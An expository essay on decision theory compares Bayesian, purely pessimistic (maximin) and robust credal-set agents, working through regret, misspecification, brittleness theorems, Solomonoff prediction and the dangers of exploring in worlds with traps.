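# Bayesian, Pessimistic and Robust Agents: Trade-offs Between Performance and Brittleness

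## The three kinds of agent and how they are compared

Decision theory studies how an agent should act when it does not know what world it is in. A Bayesian agent assigns a probability to every possibility, updates those probabilities as evidence comes in, and takes the action with the best average outcome. It does very well when its beliefs about the world are right, but when they are wrong it can lose heavily while remaining confident. In 1950 the statistician Abraham Wald defended a different rule for cases where no probabilities are available, which is to choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. A pessimistic agent that follows this rule is guaranteed a minimum outcome in every world, but it passes up many opportunities and may never learn anything.

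Economists, statisticians and researchers in reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards) have proposed a wide range of agents between these two, which assume the worst about some things and rely on probabilities for the rest. These robust agents are meant to keep most of the Bayesian agent's payoff while avoiding brittleness, meaning a large loss caused by a small error in the agent's model.

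### Environments, hypotheses and regret

An agent's *environment* is whatever determines the probability of each observation the agent might make after an action. A slot machine that pays out on 30% of pulls is an environment. A *policy* is a complete rule for choosing actions based on past observations, such as "pull the lever that has paid best so far, and try another one every tenth pull".

The agent's *hypothesis class* is the set of descriptions of the environment it considers, for instance "this coin is fair" and "this coin has two heads". A *prior* is the probability it gives each hypothesis before seeing anything, say one half each. *Bayes' rule* multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the chance of the observation under that hypothesis, and rescales the results to add up to one. If the coin lands heads once, the probability that it has two heads rises from one half to two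 thirds.

*Regret* compares the agent with one that knew the environment from the start. It is the payoff of the best policy for that environment minus the payoff the agent got. An agent that spends 100 pulls on a machine worth 0.6 a pull, when another machine is worth 0.8, has a regret of 20.

*Realizability* is the assumption that the true environment is in the hypothesis class, and *misspecification* is the failure of that assumption. Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, illustrates both with an agent that watches coin flips. The agent assumes that the flips are independent and that the coin has a fixed bias, with every bias equally likely initially. After h heads in n flips, it gives the next head a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2). If the coin does have a fixed bias, this probability converges to it. If the flips alternate, all the agent's hypotheses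 are false, and its prediction settles at one half, which misses the pattern but is a tolerable approximation. The agent does worse on a sequence of one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. At the end of each long run, it gives a probability of about two thirds to the side that just came up, but the next run consists entirely of the other side. Misspecification can therefore be nearly harmless, or it can mislead the agent repeatedly.

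A *trap* is an action whose bad consequences the agent cannot undo. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* (Matolcsi, 2023) gives the standard example of two environments. In one, a certain first move leads to heaven forever and any other leads to hell; in the other, the outcomes are swapped. No policy has low regret in both, because the agent must make its first move before it has any evidence about which environment it is in.

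### From one distribution to all of them

Write V(π, e) for the expected payoff of policy π in environment e. A Bayesian agent with a probability distribution P over environments chooses the policy that maximises

Σ P(e) · V(π, e), summed over all e in its hypothesis class.

A purely pessimistic agent uses no probabilities over environments, and maximises

min V(π, e), taken over every environment e it can conceive of.

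A robust agent can stand anywhere between them. In the simplest version it has a *credal set* C, a closed convex set of probability distributions, and maximises

min Σ P(e) · V(π, e), taken over every P in C.

This is the *maximin rule*. "Closed" means that the set includes its own boundary, and "convex" means that it includes every average of its members. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, gave a simple example on the podcast AXRP (2021). The agent assigns an event an interval of probabilities, perhaps from 0.3 to 0.45, instead of the single probability a Bayesian would assign.

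Lim and Park (2026) describe the two extremes in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*. If C contains only one distribution, the minimum is the average under that distribution, and the agent is a Bayesian. If C contains all distributions, it includes those that assign probability 1 to a single environment. An average is never lower than its lowest term, so the minimum is the value in the worst environment, and the agent is a pure pessimist.

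A robust agent can also give the worst case a fixed weight, by maximising (1 − ε) times its ordinary expected payoff plus ε times its worst-case payoff. This is equivalent to applying the maximin rule to a credal set that contains every mixture of 1 − ε parts of the agent's own distribution and ε parts of any other. Other designs admit every distribution but use a penalty to make the far-fetched ones count for less.

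Gilboa and Schmeidler's 1986 working paper, *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, published as a journal article in 1989, gave the maximin rule its foundation. It begins with a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. Urn A holds 50 black balls and 50 red ones. Urn B holds 100 black and red balls in unknown proportion. A correct bet on the colour of a drawn ball wins $100. People typically do not care which colour they bet on, but they would rather bet on urn A than on urn B. No single probability fits these preferences, because they imply that black and red each have a chance below one half in urn B, yet the two chances must add up to one. A credal set can explain them. If the chance of black in urn B can be anything from 40% to 60%, a bet on either colour has worst-case expected winnings of $40, compared with $50 for urn A.

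Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that an agent acts as if it were maximising its lowest expected utility over some credal set exactly when its preferences meet the following conditions. They must be complete, transitive and continuous, and the agent must never rank an option below another that is no better in any state of the world. Mixing two options with the same sure thing must never reverse their order. When the agent is indifferent between two gambles, it must like a mixture of them at least as much as either. This last condition allows for hedging. If urn B might contain any proportion of black and red balls, a bet on either colour has a worst case of $0, but letting a fair coin pick the colour is worth $50 on average whatever the urn contains. The theorem does not determine how large the credal set should be, and choosing its size is most of the practical difficulty.

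### A safe action and a risky one

Suppose a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5, while a risky action gives 1 in a good world and −10 in a bad one. If the bad world has probability q, the risky action's expected reward is (1 − q) · 1 + q · (−10) = 1 − 11q, which exceeds 0.5 only when q is below 1/22, or about 4.5%. A robust agent whose credal set allows any q from zero up to some ceiling judges the risky action by its worst case, which is the ceiling, so it takes the risk only if the ceiling is below 1/22.

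| Agent | Value it gives the risky action | Choice | Average payoff if the true q is 1% | Average payoff if the true q is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, q = 1% | 0.89 | risky | 0.89 | −4.5 |
| Robust, q up to 4% | 0.56 | risky | 0.89 | −4.5 |
| Robust, q up to 5% | 0.45 | safe | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Purely pessimistic | −10 | safe | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The ceiling can take any value from 0 to 100%, but the robust agent's behaviour changes only at 1/22. Below that, it takes the risky action, so an agent with a 4% ceiling acts exactly like the Bayesian and gets the same average of −4.5 when the true q is 50%. Above 1/22, it never takes the risky action. Randomising does not make this change gradual. An agent with ceiling c that takes the risk with probability a has a worst case of a(1 − 11c) + (1 − a) · 0.5. This is linear in a, so the best choice is always a = 0 or a = 1 unless c is exactly 1/22.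 The example is a toy, but the pattern is common. In *Learning Against Nature*, Che, Li and Luo (2026) point to the same all-or-nothing behaviour in earlier models of worst-case belief, where payoffs are linear and the agent faces one particular decision. They obtain more moderate beliefs by evaluating a rule over a range of possible decisions.

Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, put to Kosoy the Bayesian objection that the interval is unnecessary, since one can always spread a prior over it. The two approaches can lead to different choices. If q lies somewhere between 0 and 8%, an agent with an even prior over that range uses the average, 4%, values the risky action at 0.56 and prefers it. A maximin agent assumes the worst case, 8%, values the risky action at 0.12 and declines it. Kosoy answered that any prior over the set reduces to a single distribution, which commits the agent to definite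 predictions even where it has no grounds for them. If an agent knows that every second digit of a sequence is zero and knows nothing about the others, a credal set can represent exactly that knowledge.

Gelb describes a bet that a Bayesian agent accepts and a robust agent declines. A questioner has two yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have the answer yes, and asks one of them. The bettor gains $1.10 for a right answer, loses $1 for a wrong one, and may decline. A Bayesian who assumes that the choice of question is unrelated to the answers expects to gain 5 cents, and bets. If the questioner can foresee the answers and asks a question the bettor will get wrong whenever possible, the bettor wins only when right on both questions. This happens a quarter of the time, so the bettor averages ¼ · 1.10 − ¾ · 1, a loss of 47.5 cents a round. A robust agent whose credal set covers every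 way of choosing the question finds that any bet has a negative expected value in the worst case, and declines. It also declines when the choice of question is unrelated to the answers, and so forgoes an average of 5 cents a round.

### Four questions to ask of any agent

Regret measures how well an agent does when its model is right. If the true q is 1%, the Bayesian agent has no regret, while any agent that plays safe has a regret of 0.39 a round. A worst-case rule can minimise the largest regret instead of maximising the lowest payoff.

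Agents can also be compared by what they are guaranteed when their models are wrong. This guaranteed value is the lowest expected payoff a policy can have in any allowed environment. Over all values of q, the safe action guarantees 0.5 and the risky one only −10. The guarantee depends on which environments are allowed, so it is only as reliable as the reasons for choosing that set. A robust agent with a 4% ceiling on q has a guarantee of 0.56, which is higher than the pessimist's, but it does not hold if the true q is 5%.

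Agents can be compared by how fast their loss grows with the error in their model. An agent degrades gracefully if its loss grows in proportion to the error. By this standard the Bayesian in the example does better than its −4.5 suggests. It has regret only if its estimate and the true q fall on opposite sides of 1/22. The regret is then 11 times the distance from the true q to 1/22, which is never more than 11 times the error in the estimate. A Bayesian who believes 1% when the truth is 6% has a regret of only 0.16 a round. But the factor of 11 is the gap between the risky action's two payoffs, so it rises with the stakes. If the −10 payoff were −1,000, the factor would be 1,001, and an agent that put q at zero when it was really 1% would have a regret of about 9.5 a round. Most people would call that agent brittle even though its loss is still proportional to the error, so the size of the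 factor matters as well as the shape of the curve.

The agents can also be compared by whether they learn. Matolcsi calls a hypothesis class learnable if there are policies whose average regret shrinks towards zero in every environment in the class as the agent grows more patient. Any collection of ordinary slot machines is learnable, but the heaven-and-hell pair is not. To learn, an agent must also be able to change its beliefs. Suppose each round is independently good or bad, and the true chance q of a bad round is 50%. A Bayesian whose only hypothesis is q = 1% will keep taking the risk for ever. If it had given q = 50% a probability of just 0.1%, two bad rounds at the start would raise that to about 71%, and the agent would switch to the safe action after losing 20 points.

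Such evidence changes nothing for a pure pessimist. Lim and Park point out that when the data are possible in every state of the world, updating each member of the set of all distributions gives back the same set. Smaller credal sets can be just as unresponsive to evidence if they allow the world to change from round to round. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a choice between two slot machines. The first pays out with a chance between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second with a chance between 0.4 and 0.8, and an unknown mechanism resets both chances every round. The maximin agent plays the second machine because its chance of paying out is at least 0.4, and it stays there even if the first keeps paying more. Aryal and colleagues defend this as correct, since an adversary could be using the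 first machine as bait. The defence is sound if such an adversary is a real possibility, but if both machines are ordinary ones with fixed chances, the agent is failing to learn which pays more.

When a robust agent updates several priors, its best plan and its best choice after the evidence generally do not agree, as *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) explains, whereas a Bayesian's always do. Suppose someone draws a ball from Ellsberg's urn B, which holds black and red balls in unknown proportion, and tosses a fair coin. The agent can pay 0.4 for a ticket that pays 1 on heads. Before deciding, it will hear whether the coin and the ball "match", meaning heads with black or tails with red. If it plans to buy in either case, its expected gain is 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 whatever the urn contains. But once it hears "match", the chance of heads equals the share of black balls, which could be anything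 from 0 to 1. The worst case is now an expected loss of 0.4, so the agent refuses the ticket. It would also refuse after hearing "no match". A robust agent therefore needs a further rule on whether to carry out its original plan or apply the maximin rule afresh after each observation.

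## Proofs about the Bayesian agent: its guarantees and its failures

A Bayesian agent has a strong guarantee when the truth is among its hypotheses and it can recover from any mistake it makes while learning. If either condition fails, the agent can keep losing forever.

### When the truth is in the class

As the agent grows more patient, the average regret of the policy that does best under its prior approaches zero in every environment in the hypothesis class. This holds if the class is learnable and countable, payoffs are bounded, and the prior gives every environment in the class nonzero probability.

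*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives a short proof. Multiply the regret in each environment by its prior probability, and call the sum of the results the weighted regret. Because the class is learnable, some policy has vanishing regret in every environment. Its weighted regret vanishes too: a finite number of hypotheses hold, say, 99.9% of the prior, and a patient enough agent has tiny regret in all of them, while the others can add no more than 0.1% of the largest possible loss. The Bayesian's policy minimises the weighted regret, so its own total is at least as small. No term in that total is negative, so for every environment e

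regret in e ≤ weighted regret / P(e),

and this also goes to zero.

Dividing by P(e) makes the bound weaker for environments with a low prior probability. If the weighted regret is 0.001 a round, an environment with a prior probability of 1% has a regret of at most 0.1 a round. For an environment with a prior probability of one in a million, the bound is 1,000 a round, which is useless if payoffs lie between 0 and 1. The guarantee still holds in the end, but the agent may need to be far more patient to benefit from it.

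Besides slot machines, the theorem covers worlds with a finite number of hidden states in which the agent can always get from any state to any other. Gelb also cites a theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins about the agent's beliefs. If the agent gives the truth some prior probability, it will eventually make accurate predictions about what it observes under the policy it is following. Its beliefs about what would happen under other policies can stay wrong.

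### When every hypothesis is false

Gelb argues that realizability almost never holds outside textbooks. An agent cannot hold a hypothesis that takes more computation than the agent can do, and modeling a world that contains the agent takes more than that. Two agents that model each other cannot both have perfect models, since each would then have a perfect model of itself.

A reader of Gelb's essay objected that a learner can sometimes identify a hypothesis without being able to compute it. Suppose an unknown function takes a network and returns either the size of its largest fully connected group or the size of its largest group with no connections. Both are hard to compute in general, but a learner that can choose the network can submit a fully connected one and see whether the function returns the number of nodes or 1. A respondent in the same discussion accepted the example but called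 such cases contrived, and said that no hypothesis class that is practical to write down and feasible to learn will contain an exact description of the universe.

Robert Berk showed in 1966 where a Bayesian's beliefs go when all its hypotheses are false. If the observations come from a fixed distribution p, then under regularity conditions the posterior concentrates on the hypothesis q with the smallest *Kullback–Leibler divergence* from p:

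D(p, q) = Σ p(x) · log( p(x) / q(x) ), summed over all outcomes x.

This is how far, on average, q's log-probability for an outcome falls below p's. Each observation multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of the probabilities they gave it, so over many rounds the odds increasingly favor the hypothesis with the smaller divergence.

The closest hypothesis in this sense need not lead to the best action, because the divergence measures errors of prediction and not how much reward the agent loses by acting on them. In the earlier example, the safe action gives a reward of 0.5, and the risky one gives 1 in a good round and −10 in a bad one, so the risk is worth taking only if fewer than about 4.5% of rounds are bad. Suppose the true share is 6%, the agent sees after every round whether it was good or bad, and its only two hypotheses are 4% and 10%. The divergence is 0.0045 for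 the 4% hypothesis and 0.0102 for the other. After 10,000 rounds, 600 of them bad, an agent that began with even odds favours 4% by more than 10²⁴ to one. It then takes the risk every round and averages 0.34 instead of 0.5. The 10% hypothesis is further from the truth but would have led the agent to choose the safe action.

The loss can be much larger when the agent cares about rare events. Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2015), in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, consider an agent whose hypotheses are all bell curves. If the true distribution has finite variance, the posterior converges on the bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation. That curve gives an outcome at least six standard deviations from the mean a chance of about two in a billion. Other distributions with the same mean and standard deviation give it a chance of up to 1 in 36, which is 14 million times higher.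 Owhadi and colleagues call this comparison almost perversely extreme, because a moderate amount of data would reveal such a distribution. A distribution that looks like a bell curve in the middle but has somewhat fatter tails is harder to detect, and the agent would still underestimate the chance of catastrophes, which lie in the tails.

A mixture of false hypotheses can predict better than any one of them. In the example with bad rounds, giving two thirds of the weight to 4% and one third to 10% produces a forecast of exactly 6%, and an agent that kept this mixture would play safe. Bayes' rule does not keep it, because the posterior goes to a single hypothesis. Massari (2025), in *Under-reaction*, studies an agent that moves only part of the way:

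new belief = (1 − α) · old belief + α · Bayesian update, with α between 0 and 1.

This under-reacting agent trades with a Bayesian in a market where they can bet on every possible event. The two have the same information, the same finite list of hypotheses and the same patience. Massari proves that the under-reacting agent does not lose all its wealth to the Bayesian on any sequence of events. If some mixture of the hypotheses is more accurate than any single hypothesis, and α is small enough, the Bayesian loses all its wealth to the under-reacting agent.

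The result is only limited evidence against Bayes' rule. Massari notes that the under-reacting agent's beliefs about whole sequences are themselves those of a Bayesian with different, more complicated hypotheses. In the example, adding 6% to the list would solve the problem just as well. Under-reaction helps an agent that does not know what to add. Massari expects such cases to be common in models of investment, where the prior often covers only a finite set of models.

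### Three patterns outside the class

Berk's theorem assumes that all the observations come from one distribution. Gelb's coin sequence, in which each run is twice as long as the one before, breaks that assumption. After a run of length L there have been about 2L flips, and the side that just came up accounts for L + L/4 + L/16 + … = 4L/3 of them, or two thirds. The next run is 2L flips long, and the other side needs a third of it to catch up. An agent that uses Laplace's rule of succession, as Gelb's does, and guesses the likelier side is therefore wrong on about a third of all flips, however long it watches. This is better than guessing at random, but an agent that repeated the last outcome would be wrong only once per run.

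Matolcsi shows that an agent can have low regret on a broad class of environments and still behave badly outside it. In the example, action X loses nothing and action Y loses 1 point, whatever the agent observes. The hypothesis class contains only bandits, environments in which each observation depends only on the current action and chance. The agent plays Y as long as the observations run 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, and after the first deviation it plays X forever. In a bandit where 0 and 1 are equally likely, it loses 1 point in the first round, ½ on average in the second, ¼ in the third, and so on, for a total of 2. The expected total loss is at most about 2.2 points in any bandit, which is negligible over a long life, so the agent has low regret on the whole class. But in an environment outside the class where the observations always alternate between 0 and 1, starting with 0, it loses a point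 every round.

The agent still fails when there is a little noise. Matolcsi describes a variant that plays Y whenever the numbers of 0s and 1s seen so far are close and there have been few repeats. These conditions still almost never hold for long in a bandit, but they can hold indefinitely in a world that mostly alternates. Adding alternating environments to the class leaves the same problem with other regular patterns, such as one based on the square-free numbers.

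Matolcsi asks why anyone would build an agent with this flaw. An exactly optimal Bayesian would not have it. Suppose the agent knows that its actions do not affect what it observes, and at least one of its hypotheses assigns a nonzero probability to every finite sequence. Replacing Y with X then improves its expected payoff after any history, so it never plays Y, even if all its hypotheses are false. But computing the exactly optimal policy is usually infeasible, and for practical algorithms one can normally prove nothing stronger than low regret.

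The optimal Bayesian loses this protection once it suspects that its actions affect its observations. In Matolcsi's Morse-code example, playing Y again loses 1 point more than playing X, and the agent also loses 10 points when it observes a 1 and nothing when it observes a 0. The observations are independent of the actions, so the agent should always play X. After some rounds, however, the observations begin to spell out a message in Morse code: play Y until round 1,000, and 1,000 rounds of 0s will follow. The agent complies, but the promised reward does not come. A new message contains an apology and the same offer for round 10,000, and so on.

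Whether the agent keeps complying depends on its prior. Suppose that, for every n, the agent gives a fair amount of probability to the hypothesis that such a message appears before round 10ⁿ and is true, while all its other hypotheses make Morse code extremely unlikely. After the message repeats a few times, the agent's probability that it is true can be at least one half. A broken promise rules out one of these hypotheses but does not rule out the next.

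Let the agent value a payoff t rounds away at γᵗ of its size, which gives it an effective lifetime of about 1/(1 − γ) rounds. At round t, compliance costs 1 point now and, if the message is true, saves about 10 points around round 10t. The agent complies as long as

½ · 10 · γ⁹ᵗ > 1, or roughly t < ln 5 / (9(1 − γ)) ≈ 0.18 / (1 − γ).

With an effective lifetime of a million rounds, the Bayesian agent complies until about round 179,000. A more patient agent complies for proportionally longer, so the average regret does not shrink. The class is learnable, none of its hypotheses contains a trap, and each has nonzero prior probability, so realizability is the only condition of the positive theorem that fails.

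### A universal predictor that learns half of a pattern

The Morse-code example needs a strange prior. A more natural choice is the one that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, which gives weight to every computer program and more weight to shorter ones. The weight of a string x of 0s and 1s is

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p), summed over all programs p whose output begins with x,

and the predicted chance that a 1 comes next is M(x followed by 1) / M(x). If the data come from any computable distribution, these predictions converge to the true probabilities. The coin sequence that defeats Laplace's rule is computable, so it poses no lasting difficulty here.

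The harder case is a sequence with a simple rule in one part and no computable rule in the rest. Suppose every even bit repeats the bit before it, while the odd bits are arbitrary. Solomonoff's class may contain no true hypothesis about the whole sequence, even though the even bits are easy to predict. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, proved that Solomonoff's predictor still learns the even bits if its probabilities for 0 and 1 are rescaled to add up to one. More generally, if a computable rule sometimes predicts the next bit and is always right when it does, the rescaled predictor's probability for the correct bit at those places converges to 1, even if the other bits are chosen to mislead it.

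The proof concerns programs that print the sequence so far and then get one of the predictable bits wrong. Because the rule is computable, a machine can detect the error and stop, which turns each of these programs into one that prints a finite string and halts. As the sequence grows, the total weight of the programs that print a string and halt becomes negligible compared with the total weight of all programs whose output begins with that string. The wrong bit's share of the probability therefore goes to zero.

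The result holds only if the agent rescales the probabilities of 0 and 1 to add up to one. The raw probabilities add up to less because some programs print the sequence so far and then stop or run on without printing anything more. Lattimore and colleagues constructed a sequence in which every even bit is a copy, but these programs repeatedly get so much weight that the raw probability of the correct bit does not converge to 1, though it stays above a fixed positive level.

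Lattimore and colleagues left open what happens if the rule is random, for instance if each even bit has an 80% chance of being 0. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, answers this question for a related predictor that uses a reflective oracle. This is an idealised device that answers questions about the probable output of programs, including programs that consult the same oracle. It answers randomly where a definite answer would lead to a contradiction. With the oracle, the predictor's hypotheses can use its own forecasts.

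Kusum's proof uses this to build a comparison hypothesis that follows the rule wherever it applies and copies the predictor's forecasts everywhere else. The comparison hypothesis is then in the predictor's class even though the truth may not be, and the predictor can never fall far behind it. The same argument covers a rule that says only that the chance of a 1 lies in some interval. Let dₜ be the distance between the forecast at time t and the interval. Then

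2 · (expected sum of all dₜ²) ≤ (K + C) · ln 2,

where K is the length in bits of the shortest description of the rule and C is a constant. If K + C is 100 bits, the expected number of forecasts that miss the interval by more than 0.1 is at most about 3,500, over an infinite sequence. For Solomonoff's ordinary predictor, the question about random rules is still open.

These theorems weaken the claim that a Bayesian cannot learn a partial rule unless it can model everything else, since one with a broad enough prior can. But no computer can run either predictor exactly, and the theorems concern an observer that only predicts. An agent that acts must also weigh hypotheses in which an action that lowers reward now brings a large reward later, as in the Morse-code example. Matolcsi is unsure whether an agent with a Solomonoff-style prior would learn to play X there.

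### How a tiny change can reverse a conclusion

So far the agent's hypotheses have been wrong in ways one could describe in advance. Owhadi and colleagues ask how much a Bayesian's conclusion can change if its model is wrong by an arbitrarily small amount. They measure the difference between two distributions by *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. They start with almost any standard model of a continuous quantity, together with a prior, and consider all models and priors within some tiny distance of it. If the measurements are precise enough, the posterior estimates from this set cover the entire range of values that the estimated quantity can take in the original model, however many data points there are.

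The simplest example is estimating the mean of a quantity between 0 and 1 from one observation, at 0.5. Model A is a family of distributions with a parameter θ between 0 and 1. Most of the probability moves towards 1 as θ increases and towards 0 as θ decreases. All values of θ are equally likely beforehand. Given the observation, the estimated mean is 0.5 by symmetry.

Model B is the same, except that for every θ below 0.999 the probability density in a narrow gap around 0.5 is a billion times lower. Narrowing the gap can make the total variation distance between the models as small as one likes. But the observation fell in the gap, so under model B it is very unlikely for nearly all values of θ. Values above 0.999 had only 0.1% of the prior, but they end up about a thousand times more probable than all the rest together, and the estimated mean is close to 1. A third model, which lowers the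 density in the gap for all but the lowest values of θ, gives an estimate close to 0.

Knowing more about the distribution does not remove the problem. In Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2013), in *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World*, the agent fixes its prior beliefs about the averages of X, X², X³ and so on up to the k-th power, and leaves everything else open. As the measurements become more precise, the lowest and highest possible estimates of the mean go to 0 and 1, for every k and any number of data points. The precision this takes can be extreme, however. Owhadi and colleagues give a lower bound on the highest estimate after one observation with measurement error δ:

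1 − 4e · (2kδ/e)^(1/(2k+1)), where e ≈ 2.718.

The bound guarantees an estimate of at least 0.9 only when the error is no more than about one part in a million for k = 1, or about 2.5 parts in 10¹⁵ for k = 3. Brittleness may occur at larger errors, since this is only a bound, but the theorem alone does not show that ordinary measurements are precise enough to cause it.

Wallstrom and Higdon (2013), in *Is Bayesian inference "brittle"?*, accept the mathematics but reject the conclusion that Bayesian inference is brittle. In their example, four data points between 0.15 and 0.40 come from a distribution with a true mean of 0.30, and the ordinary Bayesian estimate is 0.26. To push the estimate towards 1, a modeller has to cut notches at exactly those four points out of every distribution with a mean below 0.99. The distributions that remain are absurd, because with a mean of 0.99 the chance of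 four values of 0.40 or less is about 10⁻³⁸. Placing the notches requires seeing the data first, and nobody would then believe the resulting model.

Owhadi and colleagues reply that the worst prior in a sensitivity analysis always depends on the data, so the objection would rule out this way of testing robustness. They also deny that the bad models are isolated exceptions. To show this, they forbid deep gaps by requiring every model to give the observed data a probability within a factor α of a reference value. They estimate the chance that a quantity between 0 and 1 exceeds 0.75, when its mean is expected to be 0.375. Before any data, this chance could be at most 0.5. With α = 1, all models give the data the same probability, so the bound stays at 0.5 but the agent learns nothing. With α = 2, the highest possible estimate rises to 0.8, and with α = 10, it rises to 0.99.

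If the tolerance applies to each data point separately, more data make the problem worse. With n points and a tolerance factor of γ for each, the highest possible estimate is 1/(1 + γ^(−2n)). A tolerance of 10% allows an estimate as high as 0.87 after 10 points and 0.9999 after 50. This is why Owhadi and colleagues call learning and robustness antagonistic. An agent learns from data only because its hypotheses assign the data different probabilities, and small errors in those probabilities add up just as the evidence does.

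The choice of distance matters a great deal here. A narrow gap barely changes the total variation distance, but limiting the ratio of two models' probabilities for every outcome would rule out a deep gap. One could also use the Kullback–Leibler divergence from Berk's theorem, but Owhadi and colleagues object that discrete data can never confirm that a model is close in that sense, and that small changes still have unlimited effects as the data accumulate.

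The brittleness disappears if the number of possible outcomes is small. Owhadi and colleagues describe a bag of 102 coins, one of which always lands heads while the others are fair. Someone draws a coin at random and gets ten heads in ten flips, so the chance that it is the coin that always lands heads is 0.91. If the "fair" coins actually land tails 51% of the time, the correct figure is 0.93. An agent that assumes they are fair and miscounts the coins as 100 still calculates 0.91. In a later blog post, *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference: An Update*, Owhadi and Scovel agreed with a commenter that dividing a continuous quantity into coarse enough intervals restores robustness. However, the agent can then no longer learn the finer details.

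Another commenter, the statistician Christian Hennig, asked why a Bayesian should worry about priors that nobody would choose. Owhadi and Scovel conceded that a prior that gives weight to every neighbourhood is robust if the truth is in the model and the parameters lie in a bounded range. Robust here means that a small change to the prior has little effect on the typical conclusion from a large random sample. But they argue that even a smooth and sensible-looking prior can lack this robustness if the model is misspecified.

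Wallstrom and Higdon have the stronger argument for an agent that faces ordinary errors rather than errors tailored to its data. The theorem is more troubling for some robust agents. Suppose an agent's credal set contains every model within a small total variation distance of its best model, and the agent updates all of them on precise data. The updated estimates of a quantity then cover its whole possible range, so the maximin rule makes the agent act as if it had learned nothing about that quantity.

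### Failures when the truth is in the class

A Bayesian agent can also fail when one of its hypotheses is exactly right. Suppose an agent can stay where it is, for a payoff of 0.5 a round, or go through a door and never return. It assigns 60% probability to the hypothesis that the payoff behind the door is always 0, and 40% to the hypothesis that it is always 1. The expected payoff of going through is 0.4 a round, so the agent stays. If the payoff behind the door is 1, the agent's regret is 0.5 a round forever. Both hypotheses predict the same observations for an agent that stays, so its probabilities never change. The positive theorem does not apply because no policy has low regret under both hypotheses, so the class is not learnable.

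Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter proved in 2015 that priors over all computable environments can have the same defect. AIXI, Hutter's idealised Bayesian agent, has a prior that gives some weight to every computable environment and more to those with shorter programs. Which programs are short depends on the programming language. For any computable policy, Leike and Hutter constructed a language in which a very short program describes a world that behaves normally while the agent follows that policy, but gives no further reward once the agent deviates. With this *dogmatic prior*, AIXI follows the policy as long as it expects more than a tiny future reward from doing so, even if the policy is poor. Giving every computable environment some weight therefore does not ensure that an agent explores.

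An obvious remedy is to force the agent to explore, but in a world with traps this is dangerous. Suppose the agent pulls an untested lever with probability 1/t in round t, starting from round 2. The chance that it has not pulled the lever by round T is

(1 − 1/2) · (1 − 1/3) · … · (1 − 1/T) = 1/T,

which goes to zero. If the lever is fatal, only one such agent in a thousand survives to round 1,000. Suppose instead that the probability falls faster, as 1/t². The chance of never pulling the lever is then one half. Half of these agents survive if the lever is fatal, but the same half never find out if it is wonderful.

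Michael Cohen, Elliot Catt and Marcus Hutter proved a general version of this dilemma. They studied agents guaranteed to approach the best achievable expected future payoff in every computable environment. Such an agent must keep testing possibilities it has good reason to think are bad. Under an assumption about the dangers in its true environment, they showed that it will, with probability 1, eventually destroy or incapacitate itself. The guarantee still holds because it compares the agent only with the best policy from its current position. Once the agent is in a trap, every policy does equally badly, so it counts as optimal.

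## Proofs about the purely pessimistic agent: its guarantee and why it does not learn

A purely pessimistic agent will not pull an untested lever that might be fatal if it knows of a safe alternative. Its guarantee is that no other policy has a higher worst case, which follows from the agent's definition. This guarantee requires no prior and holds in worlds with traps.

### What the guarantee is worth

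Suppose the agent has 1,000 pulls to divide between two slot machines, each of which pays between 0 and 1 per pull. It can conceive of a world in which neither machine ever pays. Every policy earns 0 in that world, and no policy can earn less than 0 in any world, so every policy has a guaranteed value of 0 and the maximin rule permits all of them. Even if the left machine has paid 1 on every pull and the right machine has paid nothing, the agent can switch permanently to the right machine without violating the rule.

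Now suppose the agent knows that the left machine always pays exactly 0.01. The best guarantee rises to 10 points, and the agent can secure it only by never pulling the right machine, because a single pull would reduce the total to 9.99 if that machine never pays. If the right machine pays 1 every time, the agent ends with 10 points instead of 1,000.

The guarantee is therefore only as strong as the agent's existing knowledge of its safest action. If the agent rules nothing out, the worlds it considers possible include one in which every action ends in disaster, so no policy can guarantee a better outcome.

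### Why evidence does not help

Suppose an agent watches coin flips, and its credal set contains every probability distribution over sequences of heads and tails. It has seen some sequence x, which can be of any length, such as a thousand heads in a row. For any number r between 0 and 1, one distribution in the set gives probability r to "x, then heads" and 1 − r to "x, then tails". This distribution gave x probability 1, so after x it gives heads probability r on the next flip. Since r was arbitrary, the agent's interval for the probability of heads on the next flip runs from 0 to 1, exactly as it did before the first flip.

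It does not help to ban such dogmatic distributions by requiring every distribution in the set to give positive probability to every finite sequence. Mixing the distribution above with a tiny share of fair coin flipping satisfies this requirement and can change the prediction after x by an arbitrarily small amount, so the interval loses only its endpoints.

The statistician Peter Walley proved a general version of this in 1991, for any type and amount of data. The choice of updating rule does not fully explain the failure to learn either. The standard rule, *generalised Bayes*, applies Bayes' rule to each distribution in the credal set. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) compares it with two alternatives and shows that one, the geometric rule, also cannot update without prior information, however strong the evidence.

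A small amount of prior information can be enough. Course slides from NC State (2022) give a formula for a credal set that mixes 1 − ε parts of one prior with ε parts of any other. Suppose a coin lands heads either 80% of the time or 20% of the time, and the agent's own prior gives the two hypotheses even odds. Eight heads in ten flips are R = 4,096 times more probable under the 80% hypothesis. The lowest probability that the set then gives this hypothesis is

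½(1 − ε)R / (½(1 − ε)(R + 1) + ε).

With ε = 0.99, the ten flips raise the lowest probability from 0.005 to 0.95. With ε = 1, the numerator is zero whatever the data, so a completely pessimistic agent can never learn what the 99% pessimistic agent learns from those flips.

### Belief inertia

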